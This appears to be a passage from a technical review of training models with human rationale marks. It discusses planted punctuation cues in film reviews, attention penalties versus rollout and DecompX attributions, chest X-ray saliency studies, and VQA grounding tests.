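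Reich and Schultz corrected the training inputs by adding missing objects and fixing wrong ones. They then tested the models on out-of-domain questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. Adding VisFIS to the training raised accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 1.7 points without the corrections. The relevant objects came from detailed annotations used to generate the questions by computer, so crowd marks on ordinary questions may help less.

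### Punctuation planted in film reviews

A random-mark comparison can't show whether a model still uses the exclamation mark. To test this, Herrewijnen and colleagues planted almost the same cue as in the invented film-review example. They altered 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews. In the positive reviews they altered, they replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark, and in the negative ones, every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark.

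Each model was tested on three sets of reviews. One had the same punctuation cue as the training data, one had the cue reversed, so that positive reviews were full of question marks, and one was unmodified. A model that relies on the punctuation should do almost perfectly on the same cue, fail on the reversed cue and score in between on unmodified reviews.

The random marks left out the planted punctuation, as human marks nearly always would. Both kinds of marks therefore discouraged attention to the cue, and the comparison shows what the human choice of words added. These are BERT's F1 scores with the mean squared error penalty:

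| Test reviews | Share of training reviews with the cue | No marks | Human marks | Random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cue | 25% | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Reversed cue | 50% | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Reversed cue | 75% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Unmodified | 25% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Unmodified | 50% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Unmodified | 75% | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

All of these models scored 1.00 on reviews with the same cue. Human marks helped most clearly in the last row, where 75% of the training reviews had the cue. They kept the model nearly as accurate on unmodified reviews as it had been with much weaker planting, and random marks did not. Across all five penalties, accuracy in this condition averaged 0.77 with human marks and 0.60 with random marks. With the cue in half the reviews, it averaged 0.83 with human marks, the same as with no marks.

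Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that human marks can reduce sensitivity to strong spurious cues, but the reversed-cue scores show how limited the reduction was. An F1 of 0.01 means that the model got almost every review wrong, so it still followed the punctuation when punctuation and opinion conflicted. Of the three readings, the human marks had taught the model "use these words" (such as "superb", when the punctuation gave no clear signal) but not "ignore the rest" (here, the punctuation).

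A stronger penalty may further reduce the model's reliance on a cue. When the cue appeared in half the reviews and the penalty used human marks, raising the penalty's weight λ clearly improved scores on the reversed cue. A developer who tunes λ for ordinary accuracy could easily choose a value too small to stop the model from relying on a cue.

With the cue in 25% of the training reviews and no marks, DeBERTa was less susceptible than BERT, scoring 0.51 on the reversed cue compared with 0.07 for BERT. At 75% planting, with mean absolute error as the penalty, human marks raised DeBERTa's reversed-cue score from 0.05 to 0.37 and random marks raised it to 0.20. Order loss raised it further, to 0.45 with human marks and 0.31 with random ones, but F1 on unmodified reviews fell from 0.88 to 0.69 and 0.73 respectively. With KL divergence, the reversed-cue score was only 0.06 with either kind of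 marks. It is hard to say how much of this is chance, because each figure averages only three runs and the standard deviations published for human marks are identical at all three levels of planting, which suggests a copying error.

### How a model can satisfy the penalty in its last layer

Nobody knows in advance which words to reverse for natural cues, so researchers need another way to measure reliance. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, by Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, measures it with attribution methods not used in training.

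Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird on short film-review excerpts from SST, the dataset in which a program had converted phrase ratings into marks, and averaged the F1 scores over 15 runs. They applied a penalty to attention in the last layer for some models, and for others to attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers. They then checked the models with methods such as DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network.

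The first three columns of figures in the table give the percent chance that a method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one. Random ranking would give 50. The other columns give F1.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | DecompX | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
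| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Constraint on last-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Constraint on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

The penalty on last-layer attention raised the match between that attention and the human marks from 35.6 to 78.6. The DecompX score did not change, and the score from ALTI, another independent method, rose only from 59.0 to 64.5.

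A model can satisfy the penalty while relying on words the worker did not mark, because in each layer the position of every word takes in information from other positions. By the last layer, the position of "superb" also holds information from other words. In a two-layer model, for example, the position of "superb" and the special token that summarises the text could both give all their attention to the exclamation mark in the first layer. In the last layer, the summary token could then give all its attention to "superb". If a worker marked only "superb", this model would satisfy the penalty perfectly, even though its prediction could depend on the exclamation mark.

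Attention rollout gives a different result. It assumes that, after each layer, half of a position's content comes from its own earlier content and half from the positions it attended to. After the first layer, the summary token and the position of "superb" each get half their content from the exclamation mark. The last layer mixes them equally, so half of the final summary comes from the exclamation mark and a quarter from "superb". A penalty on the last layer alone does not affect how the exclamation mark's content spreads in the first layer.

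The penalty on last-layer attention still improved results on new kinds of reviews. F1 on long film reviews rose from 91.0 to 93.1, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Since DecompX showed no greater reliance on the marked words, the improvement probably came from something else, such as the noise that Herrewijnen and colleagues describe. Joshi and colleagues had reported gains of about six points from attention penalties with the same model, training source and long reviews, but they used only three runs. Over 15 runs, the gain was about two points.

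### What happened when training forced wider reliance

The ordinary penalty on rollout changed almost nothing, because satisfying it would have made the labels harder to learn and the researchers had chosen λ for its effect on classification. They therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{label}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{rationale}}(\theta) \leq b$$

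The limit $b$ was close to the lowest rationale loss a model reached when trained on the marks alone, so a model trained under this limit could no longer improve classification at the expense of matching the marks.

With this constraint on rollout, all the attribution methods moved towards the human marks, including those not used in training. DecompX rose from 58.5 to 76.9. This is the best evidence in the study that training changed what the model relied on, but the model also became worse at its task. F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the home test set and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of the four outside collections. The same constraint on last-layer attention did not lower F1 on the home test set, but it did not change DecompX either.

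These results contradict the simple argument that a model will perform better on new data if it relies more on the words people mark. They don't show that excluding spurious cues is harmful, because the constraint required much more than that. Its target gave every marked word an equal share, so a model had to move towards relying on "acting" as much as on "superb". The marks may also have left out words the model needed, as a majority vote does when it drops "not" from "not worth the money". Since a program had produced these marks, nobody had checked that they were comprehensive.

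A milder constraint, or one that only limited reliance on words known to be irrelevant, might have hurt performance less. Ferreira and colleagues also tested only one small model on one task, and a larger model might satisfy both demands more easily.

### Can an attribution method act as referee?

The conclusion about last-layer attention depends on DecompX being more accurate than attention. Ferreira and colleagues checked this on the model without a penalty. DecompX and ALTI did best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so both are reasonable choices for the comparison.

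Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by comparing the model's output with different combinations of words hidden. On short film reviews, training BERT with a penalty based on human marks raised the score for its attention from 49 to 83 on the same ranking measure, while the score for SHAP fell from 64 to 61. Taken alone, this would suggest that the training changed only the attention weights.

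But SHAP also missed a change that was clear from the model's behaviour. With the punctuation cue in 75% of training reviews, human marks raised F1 on unmodified reviews to 0.83, compared with 0.57 for random marks, yet the two models' SHAP scores were 55 and 52. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that SHAP may not detect subtle changes. If an independent method shows no change, that is therefore a reason to doubt the training, but it doesn't prove that reliance stayed the same.

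In experiments by Ying and colleagues, a model was more often right where its attributions were both plausible and faithful, but not where they were plausible and unfaithful. This is a further reason not to judge a model by plausible attributions. None of the measures they tried, such as whether the model answers correctly from the marked regions alone, predicted out-of-domain accuracy better than ordinary accuracy did.

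### Medical scans with cues inside the marked region

The punctuation cue is easy to separate from the evidence because it consists of two symbols that hardly anyone would mark. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues compared such a cue with more natural ones in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019).

One experiment used artificial images containing one or two crosses, and the network had to tell how many. A small box in one of two corners indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and failed completely in the test. Methods that discouraged the network from using anything outside the crosses made it more accurate, and networks whose attributions matched the crosses better tended to do better in the test.

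The tests of natural cues used chest X-rays, and the network had to recognise an enlarged heart in one task and pneumonia in the other. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one source of scans, and 90% of those with pneumonia had scans from the same view, either front to back or back to front. The test data reversed both patterns. The mask for hearts was a simple circle that left out the edges of the image, and the mask for pneumonia was a set of boxes around the diseased areas.

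The table shows some of the training methods. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.50. The match is the overlap (IoU) between the mask and the network's integrated gradients.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: match | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
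| Same internal response to whole and scrambled images | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Gradient penalty on the difference between classes | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, the method with the highest AUC had the poorest match. It trained the network to respond the same way to the whole image and to a copy with the pixels outside the boxes scrambled. AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.68, while the match fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Viviano and colleagues found no reliable link between a better match and better test results across all the networks they trained on X-rays. The gradient penalty that worked for Ross and colleagues on tiny coloured images did not help on either task.

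One likely reason is that the view affects the whole image. The average scans from the two views differ in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso, so part of the cue lies inside the boxes, where a penalty on everything outside them doesn't apply. Networks can also learn a pattern inside the mask and respond to it elsewhere.

The same problem can occur in text. If most reviews of one director's films in the training data are positive, the director's name is a spurious cue. When a worker highlights "Smith's superb direction", the highlight includes the name, so a model can match it perfectly while relying on that cue. Success against planted punctuation is weak evidence that training would work in a case like this.

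Natural cues can also be easier to overcome in one respect, because they sometimes conflict with the label. For example, a director whose films are usually praised sometimes makes a bad one, and training on its negative reviews penalizes a model that uses the director's name to predict a positive review. A perfect planted cue, as in Hase and Bansal's artificial task, always agrees with the label, so training on the labels never penalizes the model for relying on it.

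### Tests that require the relevant evidence

Testing a model on data from a different source may not expose reliance on the wrong evidence. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, examined four tests in which the common answers differ from those in training. On one, a standard model answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but for about two thirds of those correct answers it had not properly used the relevant objects. A higher score on such a test could come from better use of the evidence or from a different shortcut.

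One test was designed so that shortcuts rarely work. It uses questions about objects, such as which animal is in a picture, and alters the model's input so that a cat becomes a dog or a bird. The question stays the same, but the correct answer changes with the object. The standard model got only 16.3% of these questions right, and 3.7% without proper use of the relevant objects.

The test also showed a difference that was barely visible in ordinary accuracy. When Reich and Schultz trained the same model with corrected object lists, its accuracy rose from 40.1% to 41.7% on the original questions and from 16.3% to 64.4% on the altered ones.

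A developer could do something similar with film reviews. In "A slow start, but the acting is superb!", changing "superb" to "dreadful" should change the model's answer, but changing the exclamation mark to a full stop should not. Neither check needs an attribution method. Editing real reviews takes more care than replacing an object in a list, because a review often contains several reasons for its label. If the review also praises the story, it may still be mixed or positive after the edit, so the editor has to find all the evidence, including any the original worker did not mark.
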